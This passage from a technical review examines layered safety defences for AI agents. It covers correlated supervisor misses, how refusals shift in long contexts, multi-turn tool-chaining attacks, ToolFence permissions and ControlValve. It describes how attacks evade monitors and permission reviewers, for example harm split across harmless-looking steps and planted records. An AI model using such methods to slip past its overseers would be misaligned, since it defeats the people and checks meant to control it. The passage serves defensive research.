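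A supervisor that blocks only suspected attacks avoids this general loss, but it has to tell the invoices from an attack. Counting repeated questions and answers would flag both. Chunked reading should do better, since an invoice contains nothing dangerous, but 50 long invoices make many chunks, and any of them could be wrongly flagged. No supervisor appears to have a published false alarm rate on legitimate many-example prompts. LongGuard's many-shot set contains only attacks, and the published tests of ShadowMem, ClawSentry and LlamaFirewall use ordinary agent tasks instead of prompts built from many examples.

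Adding text to the prompt might reduce an agent's usefulness less than removing examples does. In the comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, all three worker models completed a larger share of harmless tasks with a defence called Repeated-Prompt, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. In one case the share rose from 75.7% to 83.8%, so extra text near the end of the context doesn't always make an agent less useful. But Repeated-Prompt doesn't warn about jailbreaks, it stopped few of the more advanced injections, and the test didn't measure how well the agents learned from examples.

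A test using prompts with many harmless examples would need to measure the accuracy of the agent's answers as well as the number of prompts the supervisor blocks. If the supervisor removes or rewrites examples, the agent could still complete every task but produce less accurate labels, which the completion rate alone would not show.

An average over all traffic would also hide this problem. If one harmless prompt in a thousand contains hundreds of examples and a supervisor blocks every such prompt, the overall false alarm rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. That would look acceptable in most of the tests above, even though the agent would no longer work for the company with the invoices.

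## How layers combine and where they fail

Each extra check adds delay and false alarms, so it is worth having only if it catches attacks other checks miss. Safety engineers call using several protections "defence in depth". In the Swiss cheese model, a common picture of this approach, every layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the model to AI.

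Most of the evidence on how layers fail comes from attacks other than many-shot jailbreaks. Published tests of many-shot jailbreaks show only that guardrail models can miss more attacks as prompts get longer, and that the examples in the prompt can stop a guardrail model from giving a verdict.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose one supervisor misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 2%. If the second supervisor misses everything the first one misses, both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing to the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers these cases and everything in between:

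joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are independent. In the example, the square root is 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. With these miss rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.67.

Even a 2% miss rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated false alarms.

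| Correlation | Both layers miss | At least one success in 50 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 64% | 35 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 92% | 14 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 99.5% | 7 |

The last two columns assume that the worker agent complies with every attack that gets through and that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same prompt twice will usually produce the same verdict, so repeating a prompt helps an attacker less than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from each block may do better.

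Limiting the number of attempts can help more than improving a supervisor. With a joint miss rate of 2%, cutting the attempts from 50 to 10 lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 64% to 18%. Halving the miss rate but still allowing 50 attempts lowers it only to 39%. A developer could suspend an account after several blocked attacks, although an attacker could avoid this by using many accounts.

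False alarms, by contrast, accumulate across layers, because a harmless input has to pass every one. In experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the whole stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% suggested by the results for individual safeguards.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how often different checks miss the same dangerous tool calls. The test set contained 560 actions that a supervisor should block. Four language models judged the actions, and a separate program used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns.

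| Pair | Individual miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One judge alone missed 59 actions. Adding a second judge reduced the misses to 29, while adding the fixed rules reduced them to 7, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge.

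Improving a layer doesn't always improve the stack. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. But every stack of three judges plus the rules missed the same actions as before, because the judges had already caught the additional actions that the extended rules caught.

The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they were not written for. Even if its errors are independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses. No attacker in these tests adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

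The results also depend on what happens to actions that a judge refers for human review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person is available to stop those actions and 9.8% if nobody is. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer who runs an agent overnight.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small chat model against single-message jailbreaks. Under the main attack, 74% of attempts succeeded without a defence. A guardrail model reduced this to 3%, another safeguard to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. Under a second kind of attack, the guardrail model let through 19%. The seven layers therefore gave little more protection than the guardrail model alone.

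### Why errors coincide

Some cases are hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites a newer study in which five language models each wrote a program and the majority decided the result. This improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

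It is uncertain how much of the overlap between supervisors comes from hard cases. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak tests, the failures of most pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so the overlap alone does not show that the safeguards share a flaw.

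Shared models and training data are another likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same mistakes. If two supervisors were trained on the same short texts, for instance, neither would have had much training on prompts containing hundreds of examples.

Using a judge from another developer is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not help much. In the tests of agent actions, Yang found no clear advantage for pairs of judges from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, so a stronger second judge can miss fewer attacks on its own and still add less protection than its miss rate suggests.

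Supervisors that read the same text can also fail together because the text misleads all of them. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models that read the same invoice email before approving a payment. If the email is fraudulent, a third reading adds little. The paper proposes giving monitors different sources of evidence, such as the email for one and the company's supplier records for another.

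The same idea applies to many-shot prompts. One supervisor could read the whole prompt, a second only the final request, and a third only the proposed tool call, so only the first reads the examples. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured how often such supervisors miss the same many-shot attacks.

The many-shot results in *LongGuard* are a partial guide to how layers combine. A stack containing either of the two best guardrail models would have caught nearly every prompt. The other four caught, on average, only about one in ten of the longest prompts. Even if their errors were independent, the four together would miss about two-thirds of those prompts.

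### Refusals that shift in long contexts

The worker agent's own refusals are also a layer of defence, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that they can change unpredictably as the context fills up. They used the easiest version of the AgentHarm tasks, with a hint and step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come mainly from the added text. The table shows the results as they added more random tokens after the task, up to 200,000 for most models and 150,000 for GPT-5.

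| Worker model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Ability to do tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, by at least half | Score on harmless tasks fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near the limit of its context window | Score on harmless tasks fell by 10 points |
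| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | No long test on harmless tasks |

Grok 4 Fast refused less often but also lost the ability to finish its tasks, so it did not complete more harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying. Its scores on harmful tasks rose with up to 50,000 added tokens, possibly because it refused slightly less often and could still do the work. A developer who measured only refusals would wrongly rank Grok 4 Fast as the greater risk.

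More refusals do not necessarily mean better safety either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of them. They also found that longer contexts raised the share of refusals that came after the agent had begun to act, especially with Grok 4 Fast.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also did better when the added text came before the task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a related result, that agents working with images as well as text more often failed to refuse harmful requests as they made more tool calls. Repeating the original request before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which suggests that the request had become less prominent among the tool results.

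These results come from long contexts, not many-shot attacks. The condition in the padding experiment closest to a many-shot attack filled the context with other task descriptions, some of them harmful, and told the agent to ignore them. It contained no examples of an assistant complying. GPT-4.1-nano scored lower on harmful tasks with this padding than with any other, so the extra tasks seem to have disrupted its work instead of making it more compliant.

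The main concern for a layered defence is that a long context could weaken the worker's refusals and the supervisor's recall at the same time. Many guardrail models miss more harmful content in long contexts because harmless text dilutes the evidence. No published test appears to have measured both refusals and recall on the same sessions.

### Harm spread over harmless steps

A supervisor that judges one step at a time can miss an attack in which no single step is harmful. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that take several turns, using 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. In intent hijacking, a user tries to persuade the agent to do an openly malicious task. In tool chaining, the user asks for a series of harmless-looking tool calls, as in the main test of ShadowMem.

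The table gives attack success rates for four of the six agents tested. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the agent's instructions, and Llama Guard screens the prompts.

| Worker model | Hijacking, no defence | Hijacking, Self-Reminder | Hijacking, Llama Guard | Chaining, no defence | Chaining, Self-Reminder | Chaining, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 6.9% | 24.7% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
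| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 10.3% | 46.4% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 20.7% | 55.4% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 41.4% | 73.3% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most attempts at persuasion but carried out most of the tool-chaining attacks. Its safety training helps it refuse malicious requests, but tool-chaining attacks don't contain any.

The reminder worked better against hijacking, while Llama Guard worked better against chaining. That makes them good candidates for combination, but Jiang and colleagues did not test them together. If each stopped the same share of attacks on GPT-5.1 in combination as it did alone, hijacking would still succeed about 19% of the time and chaining about 39%.

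Spreading an attack out also helped attackers who controlled the material the agent read. On GPT-5.1, a single injected message succeeded in about 2% of cases, while injections spread over several turns succeeded in 21.5%. Neither method succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

None of these attacks used many-shot examples, but they are relevant because an agent that has accepted a harmful task after a many-shot jailbreak may also carry it out in small steps, which would create the same difficulty for its supervisor. ShadowMem's running record is one way to address this.

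### Checks with a partial view

AlignmentCheck and similar supervisors assess whether an agent's behaviour still fits the user's goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that attacks can evade even checks performed by an advanced language model.

They attribute the problem partly to a loose definition of alignment. In the defences they studied, a step passes if it is "related to" the original objective and "likely to further" it. Many harmful steps can meet that standard. In the supplier handbook example, a checker might accept that the company's price list is related to the summary.

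The checker may also lack information about what has already happened. It might approve a request to email a file to "the contact on record" when its input doesn't show that the contact came from an untrusted document.

Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in these systems. Agents are useful partly because they can take steps that nobody planned, such as finding a missing document. A strict checker blocks some of those steps, while a lenient one may let an attack through. Their work concerns attacks that redirect a group of agents, so applying their argument to many-shot examples in a document is again an inference.

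### Limits outside the language model

Adding more language models doesn't remove the weaknesses they share. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that better instructions or training can strengthen a model, but that the model is still a single layer of defence with a gap in it. A layer that follows fixed rules can also fail, but persuasive text can't change how it applies them.

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) shows the advantage of checking actions outside the conversation in a simple robotics setting. An instruction to avoid an obstacle may be near the start of a conversation that grows to tens of thousands of tokens before the robot's arm gets close to the obstacle. The system therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the planned route before the arm moves, so the length of the conversation does not affect the check.

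Jha and colleagues propose ControlValve, a defence that limits the order in which agents can call one another. It generates a graph of permitted calls, then enforces the graph and a set of rules for each call. For the handbook summary, the graph might let a document agent pass text to a writing agent, which returns the summary to the employee. ControlValve would then block a call to the mail agent, whatever justification appeared in the document agent's output.

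A list of permitted calls is not enough when the task does require email, because the attacker may only need to change the recipient. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, address this with permissions that also cover the contents of a call:

1. Before the worker starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It reads the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but no outside documents.
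2. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed values or sources for its sensitive inputs, the stage of the task, and the number of uses.
3. An ordinary program checks every proposed call against these permissions before it runs.
4. If a needed permission is missing, a separate language model can review the call and grant one.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The program allows that payment once. It blocks a second payment to BillPay and any $100 payment to someone else.

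Li and colleagues tested these restrictions on 285 unauthorised calls. Permissions that named only the tool let 89% of them through. Restricting the source of the inputs lowered this to 81%, restricting the stage lowered it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses lowered it to under 2%. All the legitimate calls still passed. The test set included wrong-stage and repeated calls that the researchers had added, so the size of the last two improvements partly reflects that choice.

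On AgentDojo's prompt injections, with Qwen3-max as the worker, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. ToolFence did less well on part of AgentLAB, where the attacks take many steps. The attack success rate there fell from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4.1-mini, 20.1% of the attacks succeeded. At a success rate of 29.4% per attempt, two independent attempts give an attacker an about even chance of succeeding at least once.

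The remaining failures came partly from the language model that reviews missing permissions. False entries in several records can make a malicious step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewer may then grant too broad a permission. The attacker prepared these entries in advance and did not adapt them to ToolFence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Removing the reviewer would close this gap but make the agent less useful. In a different test, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing it hardly changed the attack success rate, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. A developer could compromise by letting the reviewer approve extra searches, but not payments or deletions.

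### After a many-shot jailbreak succeeds

Neither ControlValve nor ToolFence appears to have been tested on many-shot attacks in published work, but their designs suggest how they could limit the damage. Suppose the worker agent starts to follow the two hundred examples in the supplier handbook. ToolFence would have written its permissions from the employee's request before the agent opened the handbook, so the examples could not have influenced them. The agent would still be jailbroken, but it could not email the price list or do anything else the permissions didn't allow.

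This protection is much weaker if the employee is the attacker and pastes the examples into the request, because ToolFence treats the user's request as trusted. The model that writes the permissions would read all two hundred examples and the harmful request at the end, and might grant what the attacker wants. The test with 285 unauthorised calls contained a simpler version of this problem. All five calls that got through came from one task in which the attacker's account number appeared in the user's own request.

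A developer therefore also needs limits that no user can change, such as a rule that confidential files never leave the company. These would hold even if the worker agent, the supervisor and the model that writes the permissions all followed the jailbreak's examples. But they would not prevent harm within the agent's normal powers, so an agent allowed to delete files in a shared folder could still delete the wrong ones.

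Limits on actions also can't stop harmful text. If a many-shot prompt ends with a request for weapons instructions, the agent can answer without calling a tool, and any useful agent must be able to reply to its user. Harmful text can also be part of a permitted call. ToolFence can check an email's recipient, but it lets the worker choose inputs that its permissions treat as harmless, which might include the body of the message. A permission system misses every harmful answer, so adding one to a classifier that misses 10% of them leaves the combined miss rate at 10%.

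Protection against harmful text has to come from the worker model or from a check on what it writes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined two safeguards inside the model by filtering its original training data and then applying circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. The combination made the model robust to attacks that put a few examples in the prompt. This is the closest published case to combined layers resisting a many-shot attack, but it did not use many examples or include a supervisor.
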